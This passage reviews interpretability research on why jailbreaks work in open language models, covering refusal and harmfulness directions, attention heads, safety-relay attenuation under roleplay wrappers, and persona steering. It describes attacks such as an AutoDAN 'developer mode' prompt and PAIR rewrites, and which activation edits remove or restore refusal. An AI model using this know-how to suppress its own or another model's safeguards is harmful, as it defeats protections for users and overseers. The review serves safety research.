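Deng and colleagues interpret this as a competition between safety training and the tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue a text coherently. They used this idea to build a defence that strengthens safety heads and counteracts continuation heads. It cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11%, while the same procedure with random heads cut them only to 24%.

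The evidence for competition is good, but the experiment does not fully justify the name "continuation head", because removing any head that the model needs to write a detailed answer could make harmful answers less common. The researchers also stopped each response after 32 tokens, so they could not count answers in which the model changed course later. They left roleplay attacks to future work.

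### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

A component that matters on average may not explain why a particular prompt worked. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, developed a method called LOCA that looks for the smallest set of changes that restores refusal for one prompt. It works as follows:

1. Run the plain request, which the model refuses, and the jailbreak, which it answers. Save the residual stream of both at one layer.
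2. For every token in the jailbreak and every sparse feature, use gradients to estimate what would happen if that token had the plain run's value along that feature's direction. The best change is the one that brings the prediction for the next word closest to the plain run's.
3. Make that change, recalculate the estimates and repeat.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer restored refusal. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison, one from Yeo and colleagues, usually failed to restore it even after 20 changes. Other models needed more changes, averaging about nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3 8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B.

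Kumar and Ahuja's worked example is an AutoDAN prompt that tells Llama it is running in a special developer mode. At layer 11, two changes were enough. One strengthened a feature that normally activates after harmful requests, at the word "assistant" in the chat template. The other weakened a feature that normally activates after requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the user's message. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a concept linked to refusal and made the exchange resemble a harmless programming task. The explanation of the same jailbreak was different at layer 3, where the method needed five changes. Most of them weakened features of harmless text, but the last strengthened a feature that activates on harmless questions, and they could not explain that change.

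LOCA counts refusal as restored when the model's most likely first word is the same as for the plain request. In about 10% of eligible Llama pairs, the two responses already began with the same word. LOCA still outperformed the other methods in a check of 50 full Llama responses. Puzzlingly, it worked about as well when it copied values from randomly chosen tokens of the plain request. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of these tokens carry similar safety information. If so, LOCA's explanations may be better at identifying where refusal can be restored than what the jailbreak removed.

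Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tested the idea that a jailbreak suppresses safety features. About 99% of sparse features are inactive on any given prompt, and most tools ignore them. Swain and Dutta point out that a feature can be inactive for two reasons. The prompt may have nothing to do with it, or the prompt may drive it while other active features hold it below its threshold. They measure the second effect on a feature f as

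suppression = Σ |w(s→f)| × a(s)

The sum covers every active feature s with a negative connection w to f, and a(s) is the average activation of s. For example, if a prompt activates two story features at average levels of 4 and 5, and their connections to a burglary feature are −0.5 and −0.2, the suppression is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.

Researchers selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five models. Depending on the model, 78–100% of the candidates turned a significant share of refusals into compliance when individually set to zero, and zeroing one feature reversed 82.5% of refusals. When PAIR rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, suppression of the highest-ranked features rose two to four times and their activation fell by as much as 80%. In a separate test, amplifying the features that suppress them, without changing the prompt, increased compliance with related harmful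 requests, while amplifying random features did not.

That last test is the most informative because PAIR rewords requests, and some safety features may weaken simply because alarming words are gone. Like attribution graphs, the measure also leaves out the effects of changes in attention.

### Does the wrapper divert attention from the request?

Another popular explanation is that jailbreaks work by distraction. Swain and Dutta summarise earlier research in which attention to the harmful request falls as an attack proceeds. If attention heads at the end of the prompt attend less to "neighbour's" and "locked", they pass on less information about the harm.

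A head's attention weights at any position add up to 1, so extra tokens must take some attention from the others. Suppose a head gives the shed request 0.30 of its attention. If a roleplay wrapper takes 40% of the total and the rest keeps its proportions, the request gets 0.18, regardless of the wrapper's content. A drop in attention to the request under a jailbreak is therefore not enough to explain why the jailbreak worked. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, found consistent, localised differences in attention between jailbreaks and benign prompts, but such differences could appear whether or not the attack worked.

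A stronger test would compare wrapped prompts the model answers with wrapped prompts it refuses. It would also need to examine individual attention heads, because Zhou and colleagues broke refusal by making only a few heads attend equally to every token.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to keep the same attention patterns on the text shared by prompts with and without a jailbreak wrapper. This made jailbreaks less successful, but training models to keep the same residual stream worked about as well, within the margin of error. On a different problem, in which users push a model towards a wrong answer, the two kinds of training moved activations in very similar directions. Changing attention patterns may therefore be one way to produce a broader change in the residual stream.

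*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares successful attacks with failed ones. It starts with a score that separates harmful from harmless intent well but ranks jailbreaks in the wrong order, because successful attacks tend to score lower than failed ones. Dilution of attention might explain this, since wrapping a request reduced the attention on the system message from 0.383 to 0.225. The system message always has the same 13 tokens, so dividing the score by the attention on that message should correct for dilution. The ranking stayed reversed after this correction and after another that used all the attention weights. Prompt length explained only 4% of the variation in scores. These results are evidence against dilution as the cause of the reversed ranking, but they do not show whether diverted attention can make a model comply.

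### Does the model still register the harm?

In some jailbreaks, a model begins to answer before it recognizes the request as harmful. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace one such case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid a dangerous word in a letter puzzle and asked for instructions about the answer. The model worked out the letters separately and wrote the word without first combining them into a representation of the dangerous thing. Its activations represented the request as harmful only after it had written the word. Even then, the model started to comply. The researchers linked this to features for following instructions and for continuing a sentence grammatically. The model refused when it began a new sentence.

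A roleplay wrapper leaves the harmful words readable, so there is less reason to expect the same failure. Researchers disagree about what happens instead. He and colleagues applied their classifiers to the last token of each jailbreak prompt. In the smaller Llama 2, the classifiers labeled DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts harmless at every layer, and AutoDAN and PAIR prompts harmless in early layers but harmful by the final layers. He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks make the model represent harmful requests as harmless. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety features without erasing them. Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier finding that supports this view, that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

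Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in "LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately". They found that models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal mainly at the last token of the chat template. To check that these signals differ, they asked models to judge whether a request was harmful, in a format where a refusal-like answer meant "harmless". Adding the harmfulness direction made models judge harmless requests harmful, while adding the refusal direction made them refuse but mostly didn't change their judgement.

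He et al. trained their classifiers at the position where Zhao et al. found mainly refusal. Plain harmful and harmless requests differ there both in content and in whether the model is about to refuse, so a classifier could learn either difference. Two of the three kinds of classifier learned a direction that raises "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, which suggests that they picked up the coming response. These classifiers would label a jailbreak prompt "safe" if it removed refusal, even if the model still judged the request harmful. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe the classifier rates a prompt and how far the two late heads shift. This result is weakened because the words that define the heads' scores came from the classifiers' direction, so the two measures are partly the same.

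Some of the harm signal that survives a jailbreak may be a response to typical jailbreak language rather than to the harm in the request. In Yin and colleagues' study, average activity in the middle layers was 44% lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3. The remaining activity is substantial, but some attention heads scored higher under attack, and the attack text itself raised their scores. In one roleplay example set in a magical realm, words that named the forbidden content raised the detector's score in three models, while the scene-setting words had mixed effects. This suggests that the detector does use the request. A better test would put a harmless request in the same attack text and check whether the signal disappears.

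The answer may also differ between models, since two models can stop refusing through safety heads that do different jobs. Deng and colleagues used a task based on Zhao and colleagues' judgement test, in which the model has to accept harmful requests and reject harmless ones. Removing the safety heads from Llama 2 cut its detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. Removing them from Qwen2.5 left detection at 97.1%, but strongly amplifying them cut it to 44.6%, probably because these heads produce refusals, which are the wrong answer to harmful requests in this task.

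If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, measuring how harmful it represents a request to be may not predict whether an attack works. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* supports this, but also reports that a classifier trained on attack outcomes could still find information about success in the activations. The paper treats the separation as a hypothesis because its experiments do not identify a single causal path.

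The choice of token matters even more for roleplay. In the shed example, "the last token of the instruction" could mean the end of the request or the end of the response instructions that follow it, and only the later position can reflect the required format. The layer also matters. LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message in early layers, but shifted towards the template tokens by the middle layers. A researcher who reads only the template tokens in a middle layer could find that the refusal signal is gone and still not know whether the model recognised the burglary.

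## Which attention heads and MLP layers carry the effect of a roleplay prompt?

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the harm signal, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, at the request tokens and the assistant-start tokens. When a roleplay wrapper turned a refusal into an answer, the signal stayed strong at the request tokens but was much weaker at the assistant-start tokens. They call the proposed link between the two places the safety relay, and this pattern safety-relay attenuation. They then edited activations in four models to see which activations control refusal, and searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the attention heads and MLP layers involved.

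### Two projection scores

Let r be the average activation on plain harmful requests minus the average on their plain benign twins, and let δ be the same difference with the wrapper around both. The score measures how much of r remains in δ:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A score of 1 means the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one along the plain one's direction, and 0 means it has no component along that direction. The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when the activations come from the request tokens, and refusal transfer when they come from the assistant-start tokens.

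Suppose activations have two dimensions. At the request, the plain difference is (3, 4) and the wrapped difference is (4, 2), so harmfulness retention is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 20 / 25 = 0.8. At the assistant-start tokens, the plain difference is (6, 8) and the wrapped difference is (2, 0), so refusal transfer is (2 × 6 + 0 × 8) / (6² + 8²) = 12 / 100 = 0.12. Refusal transfer is low because the wrapped difference is a fifth as long as the plain one and has a cosine of only 0.6 with it, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

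The table shows the real scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers and over the wrappers. "Reversed" means the model stopped refusing under the wrapper, and "retained" means it still refused.

| Model | Request, reversed | Request, retained | Assistant start, reversed | Assistant start, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
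| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | – | 0.067 | – |

Qwen3 has no retained scores because it never refused a wrapped request. On HarmBench, refusal transfer was higher in every model, but the gap between the groups was about the same size.

The wrapped difference shrinks and turns away from the plain difference, mostly at the assistant-start tokens. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, it kept 88–100% of its length at the request, and its cosine with the plain difference was 0.81–0.86. At the assistant-start tokens, it kept only 17–42% of its length, and the cosine was 0.35–0.66. Shrinking separated the two groups more reliably than turning. Of the 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that had both groups, relative length was lower in the reversed group in all 20, and cosine was lower in 13.

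The gap between the groups could have come from the choice of reference, because each group's score used a plain difference computed from that group's own requests. The researchers therefore computed one reference per model and benchmark from separate requests and used it for both groups. Among wrappers with at least ten retained refusals, refusal transfer was still 0.26 to 0.45 higher when the model kept refusing.

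The scores measure less than their names suggest. The harmful request and its twin contain different words, so some difference at those tokens would survive almost any wrapper. The response instructions also come after the request, so they cannot change its activations. High harmfulness retention is therefore partly guaranteed, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge for the instructions. Low refusal transfer is also partly expected. As with the classifiers in *JailbreakScope*, the difference at the assistant-start tokens probably includes the coming refusal itself, and that part has to fade when a wrapper gets the model to answer both requests.

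A fixed score threshold for refusal doesn't work either. On AdvBench, Llama's reversed group scored 0.261 under the historical wrapper, higher than its retained groups under the academic and military wrappers (0.196 and 0.152). Those two retained groups contain only four and five requests, so the comparison is rough.

### Repairing the signal and removing it

The researchers tested whether the assistant-start activations affect refusal by making two opposite edits, one layer at a time. The repair edit adds r − δ, which is (6, 8) − (2, 0) = (4, 8) in the example, to the activations of a wrapped harmful prompt. The removal edit erases the direction r from the activations of a plain harmful prompt.

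With the best settings, repair brought refusal back to 100% in Llama, 71.1–100% in Qwen2.5 and 75.7–100% in Gemma across all four wrappers and both benchmarks. Removal turned 89–96% of Llama's plain refusals into non-refusals, 92–97% of Qwen2.5's and 56–76% of Gemma's. The edits worked best between about a third and two-thirds of the way through each network.

These results are exploratory because the same requests were used to compute the directions, choose the best layer and strength, and measure the reported rates, which probably inflates those rates. The best repairs also added 1.5 to 3 times the measured difference, moving activations further than a true restoration would. The sweeps are good evidence that editing activations at these tokens can change refusal, but the percentages do not estimate how much of the jailbreak the edit explains.

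The two edits can also have different effects in Qwen3. On AdvBench, repair raised refusal by about 100 points under the historical and red-team wrappers but by only 0.2 under the military one, while removal lowered refusals by at most 6.4 points. On that benchmark, adding the direction could produce a refusal even though ordinary refusals hardly depended on it at that position. Removal had a larger effect on HarmBench, where it lowered refusals by 33.7 points in the academic wrapper's group of requests.

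### Steering on requests kept for testing

In the next experiment, each segment's steering vector was the average activation on harmful prompts without the segment minus the average on the same prompts with it. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the vectors and chose the layers and strengths on one set of AdvBench requests, then applied them to 258 others, although most of those had appeared in earlier analyses. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers, for prompts that contained the scenario and response instructions but no persona.

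| Model | Scenario steering: harmful compliance | Scenario steering: refusal of twins | Instruction steering: harmful compliance | Instruction steering: refusal of twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

Scenario steering nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Gemma, but it also raised refusal of the harmless twins from 1.2% to 88.6%. In Llama, the rise in refusal of the twins depended on the layer. Under the military wrapper, scenario steering at layer 12 lowered harmful compliance by 31.0 points and raised refusal of the twins by 1.2 points. At layer 13, it lowered harmful compliance by 91.1 points and raised refusal of the twins by 65.5. Instruction steering at layer 13 under the red-team wrapper was much more selective,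 lowering harmful compliance by 64.0 points and raising refusal of the twins by 4.3.

The judge's usefulness labels don't help weigh these drawbacks. Under Gemma's military wrapper, scenario steering made the model refuse almost every twin, yet the share of answers the judge marked as useful rose by about 34 percentage points, so it must have marked roughly a third or more of the answers as both refusing and useful.

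When the prompt also contained the persona, scenario steering had a much smaller effect in three of the four models. It lowered harmful compliance by only 14.1 points in Llama and 10.1 in Qwen2.5, and did not lower it in Qwen3. In Gemma, it still lowered harmful compliance by 68.1 points. Steering against the persona segment lowered harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, but did not lower it in either Qwen model.

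An earlier version of the study included more controls and used slightly different prompt comparisons. Subtracting the scenario direction raised refusal from 44.1% to 81.2%, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed it by less than a point on average. Moving the scenario edit to the last five tokens of the request reduced its effect from 35.4 points to 2.9. This position control is weaker than it looks, because a direction measured at the assistant-start tokens may mean something different elsewhere in the prompt.

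The most informative control split each edit into a part along the ordinary refusal contrast, which was computed without any roleplay, and a part perpendicular to it. In one set of tests, the whole scenario edit raised refusal by 27.7 points, and the part along the refusal contrast alone raised it by 25.3. An edit of the same total length as the whole scenario edit, but pointed entirely along the refusal contrast, raised it by 35.9. Steering against a roleplay segment therefore seems to work mainly by adding ordinary refusal back, which fits the large number of refused twins. This means a successful edit is not evidence of anything specific to roleplay.

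### From layers to heads in one Llama model

The search for individual components covered only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the red-team wrapper and AdvBench, and concentrated on two comparisons. Both started with a prompt that contained the scenario and the response instructions, and replaced some of its activations with those from a prompt that lacked either the scenario or the instructions. In the shed example, the starting prompt would have the script meeting and the formatting rules but no burglar.

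The researchers first replaced the attention output or the MLP output in one layer at a time, at the assistant-start tokens. Several layers had effects, and some replacements raised harmful compliance instead of lowering it. When the replacement came from a prompt without the scenario, the attention output of layer 15 had the largest effect, lowering harmful compliance by 35.9 points. In the same comparison, replacing the MLP output of layer 12 raised it by 30.5 points, so that MLP layer seems to push towards refusal when the scenario is present. When the replacement came from a prompt without the response instructions, the attention output of layer 15 had the opposite effect, raising harmful compliance by 23.4 points, so it would be misleading to call it a jailbreak component without naming the comparison.

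They then tested single heads on 32 requests and combined the three strongest in each of two layers: heads 4, 5 and 7 of layer 15 for the scenario, and heads 4, 13 and 22 of layer 12 for the response instructions. The scenario group lowered harmful compliance by 81.2 points on those 32 requests, but by 56.2 on the 258 test requests. The instruction group lowered it by 59.4 points on the 32 requests and 29.5 on the test requests. We would expect effects to shrink this much when the heads are selected on a small sample, so the test figures are the better estimates.

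The table shows the percentage-point changes in harmful compliance on the test requests. The reverse transfer copies the component's output from the prompt with both segments into the prompt that lacks one.

| Component | Segment it was tested for | Restoring the output from before the segment | Reverse transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| All attention in layer 15 | Scenario | −37.2 | +10.9 |
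| MLP in layer 13 | Scenario | −23.3 | +7.0 |
| MLP in layer 10 | Response instructions | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Three heads in layer 12 | Response instructions | −29.5 | +1.2 |
| All attention in layer 12 | Response instructions | −23.6 | +14.7 |

In layer 15, three heads had a larger effect than the whole attention output that contains them, so the other 29 heads must partly counteract them. Results from random control groups are consistent with this. One random group of three heads from the layer raised harmful compliance by 16.3 points, and another changed it by 0.4. The two random groups in layer 12 raised it by 14.3 and 4.3 points. The researchers left one more random group in layer 15 out of the main comparison. That group happened to include head 7 and lowered harmful compliance by 37.2 points, which suggests that head 7 accounts for much of the effect.

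The controls make it very unlikely that any three heads would produce the effect, but the researchers tested only two or three of the 4,960 possible groups of three in a layer of 32 heads. In layer 15, the selected heads stood out in both directions. The reverse transfer raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points for them and changed it by less than a point for the two random groups. In layer 12, the selected heads stood out in only one direction. The reverse transfer raised harmful compliance by 11.2 points for a random group but by only 1.2 points for the selected heads, with an interval that includes zero. Evidently, the layer 12 heads that help bring back refusal when their output is restored are not the ones that break it when their output is altered.

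Replacing heads caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than steering did. Restoring the layer 15 heads raised refusal of harmful requests by 62.8 points and refusal of their benign twins by 0.4. Steering adds the same vector for every request, while this replacement copies in what the heads produced for that particular request in another run. For a benign twin, the model was generally willing to answer in that run. The heads' output must therefore differ between harmful and harmless requests. It might carry information about harm, or only the result of an earlier computation that had already determined whether the model would refuse. The twins are also a poor test of whether the replacement preserves normal answers, because the judge found most of the unedited answers incoherent or irrelevant.

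The most important components differed in other comparisons. Copying the attention output of layer 12 from the bare request into the complete wrapper had the largest effect, a fall of 46.1 points, while copying that of layer 15 did almost nothing. The leading heads in layer 12 were 12, 22 and 6, of which only head 22 was also in the group for the response instructions.

Adding the persona changed the pattern again. Restoring the layer 13 MLP output from before the scenario now lowered harmful compliance by only 5.4 points, while the reverse transfer raised it by 26.7. For the response instructions, the corresponding transfers at the layer 10 MLP lowered compliance by 11.2 points and raised it by 28.7. One plausible reason is that, when all three segments are present, several routes may lead to an answer, so undoing one leaves the others. For the persona segment, no replacement lowered harmful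 compliance by more than 2.3 points on the test requests.

### Acting out a scene or analysing it

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the layer 15 heads help distinguish an instruction to act something out from an instruction to analyse it. They wrote three pairs of prompts that differed only in this instruction, which they worded differently for each pair. In a sample of 32 requests, the model refused every request under the acting instructions and complied harmfully with 53.1% to 81.2% of them under the analysis instructions.

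Copying the heads' output from the acting prompts into the analysis prompts lowered harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, while random heads changed it by at most 3.1 points. But copying the heads' output between two differently worded analysis prompts, which should give the same result, also changed harmful compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. This weakens the evidence, because the heads are sensitive to wording as well as to the intended difference. The researchers do not claim that the heads have the proposed function.

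Another weakness of the design is that the model refused all the acting prompts, so every copied output came from a run that ended in refusal. Heads that only pass on an upcoming refusal would produce the same fall, even if they did not distinguish acting from analysing. The response instructions also kept their simulation language throughout, so the test did not separate fiction from non-fiction.

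### Looking for a route between components

The MLP layer in layer 10 and the three heads in layer 12 both affect how the response instructions work. Because the MLP layer comes first, it might act through the heads. To test this, the researchers restored the MLP layer's output from before the instructions while keeping the three heads at their values from the unedited run. If the MLP layer acted through the heads, keeping them fixed should have weakened its effect.

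On 32 requests, restoring the MLP output lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 points, whether or not the selected heads were held fixed. Holding random heads fixed instead reduced the effect to 34.4 points, a difference of two requests. Restoring the MLP layer and the heads together lowered harmful compliance by 53.1 points, well below the 75.0-point sum of their separate effects. The layer and the heads may work partly in parallel and contribute to the same outcome.

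A wider search, in which the researchers held various later components fixed, also failed to isolate the ones that received the edited signal. Fixing the layer 15 MLP output reduced the layer 15 heads' effect on harmful compliance from 40.6 points to 28.1, but so did fixing the layer 16 MLP output, which they had chosen as a control. For the layer 10 MLP, fixing one candidate and fixing one control each reduced the effect from 28.1 points to 21.9.

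These tests were probably too small to rule out a connection. In a test of 32 requests, one request changes the result by 3.1 percentage points, and the same MLP edit had measured effects of 65.6, 40.6 and 28.1 points in three separate tests of that size. Backup routes could also hide a real connection. The researchers say a failed dependency test does not prove independence.

Little of this tests the relay itself. The experiments show that activations at the assistant-start tokens affect refusal in several models, and that a few heads and MLP layers in one model influence it under one wrapper. They do not show that these components act by changing refusal transfer, which Chowdhury and colleagues say is unresolved. The depths also differ in Llama, where the scores in the table average layers 24 to 31 but the influential components are in layers 10 to 15. The weaker difference in the late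 layers could be a consequence of the earlier changes rather than how they stop the refusal. Nobody has yet restored the heads and then measured whether refusal transfer rises along with the refusals.

### A larger model, reasoning and automated prompts

The researchers repeated the measurements, but not the search for components, in three other settings. One was Llama-3.1-70B, which resisted the red-team wrapper better than the smaller models. Requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance had a harmfulness retention of 0.741 and a refusal transfer of 0.067, compared with 0.784 and 0.174 for requests that the model continued to refuse. These figures are averages over all layers, so they are not directly comparable with the table for the smaller models, but the pattern is the same.

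When Qwen3 was set to write out its reasoning before answering, harmful compliance under the wrappers was still about 91% on AdvBench and 88% on HarmBench, and refusal transfer was 0.072 and 0.009. Transfer was low for a different reason than with reasoning off. The wrapped difference at the assistant-start tokens was 38–46% as long as the plain difference, about twice the proportion with reasoning off, but it was almost at right angles to the plain difference. The scores are also harder to interpret than in a model that answers directly, because they are measured before the model has written any reasoning. A model that decides during its reasoning might have no refusal signal to lose at that point.

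In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that models write under roleplay and found cases in which models noted the safety risk but complied anyway. This is consistent with the harm signal surviving but losing its influence over the answer, though written reasoning is only indirect evidence about a model's activations.

The third setting used automatically generated roleplay prompts to check that the pattern wasn't limited to four wrappers written by the same people. The researchers used an existing method, in which language models write the scenes, to generate three candidate prompts for each of 50 AdvBench requests. At least one candidate turned a refusal into harmful compliance for 46–62% of the requests, depending on the model. In these cases, harmfulness retention was 0.876 to 0.943 and refusal transfer was 0.045 to 0.088. The researchers report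 no scores for the failed prompts, so this check can't show whether refusal transfer was lower in successful prompts than in failed ones.

Other kinds of attack may work differently. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction before the model writes anything, and that different classes of attack fall in separate regions when plotted along these two directions. The model's activations can also register harmful content while it writes the answer, even when they did not register the request as harmful. Attenuation at the assistant-start tokens would then describe only some jailbreaks. The wrappers in the roleplay study seem to mainly suppress refusal, but that study's request-level score compares average activations and does not test whether the model judges the request to be harmful.

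## Does an assumed persona override refusal, or stop it from being expressed?

A faint refusal signal at the assistant-start tokens doesn't show what weakened it. If the retired burglar answers the shed request, one possible reason is competition, in which the character's push towards answering outweighs safety training's push towards refusing. Another is a late gate, where the refusal signal forms normally but the character prevents it from affecting the output. The relay that Chowdhury and colleagues propose suggests a third possibility, that the harm signal never reaches the position where the answer begins, so there is no refusal for the character to outweigh or block.

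Researchers have tested these ideas mostly by adding and removing directions in the model's activations. This shows the approximate depth at which persona and refusal interact, but not which attention heads or MLP layers are involved.

### A direction that switches refusal off

Zhong and Li looked for a "compliant" persona direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote eight system messages telling the model to share its knowledge in full and eight telling it to withhold information, and combined each message with 15 questions. A language model scored the answers, and they kept about 200 of each kind that were coherent and showed the intended trait. The direction is the average activation at the last prompt token for the sharing messages minus the average for the withholding ones.

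The contrast is therefore between answering and withholding, not between a burglar and an assistant. Some of the withholding messages tell the model to refuse, so we would expect the direction to point partly away from refusal. It does, but only a little, with a cosine to the refusal direction of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 means exactly opposite.

Zhong and Li added this direction to the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through each network while it processed 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of its answers counted as harmful. The other 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. Zhong and Li then kept this edit and made a second one at various depths.

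| Second edit, with the persona direction already added | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Refusal direction added six layers earlier | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Refusal direction added two and four layers later | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona direction removed two layers earlier | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
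| Persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Without any edit, Llama refused 97.4% of the requests and Qwen 69.0%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts on refusal after the model has computed it. On this view, an early boost to refusal fails because the persona blocks it in later layers, while a boost after that point works. Removing the persona direction in just layers 20 to 22 restores refusal. The later repairs they tried on 50 ordinary questions caused no refusals, so these repairs did not make the models refuse everything.

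Parts of this pattern follow from the design. The researchers inserted the persona direction, so removing it at an earlier layer could not have worked, and removing it at the same layer only undoes the insertion. Removing it two layers later is more informative, because the layers in between could already have used it. This is also the only removal with a random control, although the paper's introduction implies that the control was run at the insertion layer.

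The failed early repair is hard to interpret. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly all of Llama's answers after this edit, and 95.8% counted as harmful. But a judge that rated harmful information from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01, below the unedited model's 0.05. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that this classifier can score repetitive, broken text as compliance. The two additions together may have garbled Llama's output, in which case the failure is weak evidence about a gate. Zhong and Li also suspect a separate failure here and base their claim on the removal results.

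They argue that the small cosines rule out simple cancellation, in which the persona direction just subtracts the refusal signal. But the amount subtracted depends on the added vector's length as well as its angle. If an activation scores 5 along the refusal direction, adding a vector of length 25 with a cosine of −0.2 lowers the score to 0. A cleaner test would remove the part of the persona direction that lies along refusal and steer with the rest.

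The bigger limitation is that none of the 313 test prompts contained any roleplay. The experiment is good evidence that a direction distinct from refusal can suppress refusal fairly late in the network, but it doesn't show whether wrapping a request in roleplay suppresses refusal in the same way.

### Two edits against a persona jailbreak

Bosco and Srinivasan used roleplay jailbreaks. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of looking back with attention heads as a transformer does. They defined the persona direction as the change in activations when a harmful request is wrapped in roleplay. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.30. They then edited a layer's output before it joined the residual stream to see which edits restored refusal.

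| Edit to Falcon-Mamba | Successful roleplay attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Persona direction suppressed | 79.5% |
| Refusal direction strengthened | 38.0% |
| Both | 17.5% |

If the persona only blocked an intact refusal signal, suppressing the persona should have restored most refusals, but it lowered attack success by just 2 points. If a weak refusal signal were the only fault, suppressing the persona as well as strengthening refusal should have added almost nothing. Together, the two edits lowered attack success by 64 points, compared with 45.5 for the sum of their separate effects. These results best fit competition between the persona and refusal signals. The persona could still be blocking an intact refusal signal, because a single direction probably misses some of what the persona text does, and whatever blocks refusal may have survived the edit.

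Refusal and the persona also seem to compete within the answers. When another version of the experiment strengthened refusal at several layers without suppressing the persona, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13. But 28 answers then openly moved from the disclaimer to helping. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the model takes on the character again from the prompt as it writes.

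In that version, attack success fell from 81.5% to 30.0% for persona prompts and from 87.0% to 16.5% for prompts that framed the request as fiction without assigning a character. An assigned character therefore seems harder to overcome than fictional framing alone.

The results in transformers are less consistent. In Mistral-7B, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of roleplay attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test, strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%. With a stronger persona prompt, Mistral gave harmful answers 97.0% of the time. Strengthening refusal reduced this to 77.0%, suppressing the persona reduced it to 96.0%, and doing both reduced it to 5.0%, though in a single run. The combined edit did not carry over to the other two architectures tested, a recurrent model and a hybrid.

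Persona and refusal also relate differently in transformers. In the residual streams of Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions was between +0.52 and +0.76, so the wrapper moved activations towards the refusal direction. Removing the persona direction from the stream therefore also removes much of the refusal signal. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the combined edit to Mistral's residual stream, the stronger attack succeeded every time. In the attention layers' output, before it is added to the stream, the cosine was between −0.11 and +0.17.

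Zhong and Li report a cosine of the opposite sign for the same Llama model. The two teams use "persona" to mean different things, one a willingness to answer and the other everything a jailbreak wrapper changes. Wrappers often mention rules, limits and forbidden content, and this language alone might move activations towards those of a harmful request. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports that attack text raises the scores of some harm-sensitive heads, which would fit this explanation.

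### Distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues measured persona more broadly, as distance from the model's default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and whale. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system messages, and a judge kept only those of the 1,200 answers that expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answer tokens to get a vector for each role.

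In all three models, the main variation among these vectors ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant sat almost at the professional end. The researchers then defined

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

using only answers in which the model fully adopted the role. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human or nonhuman identity.

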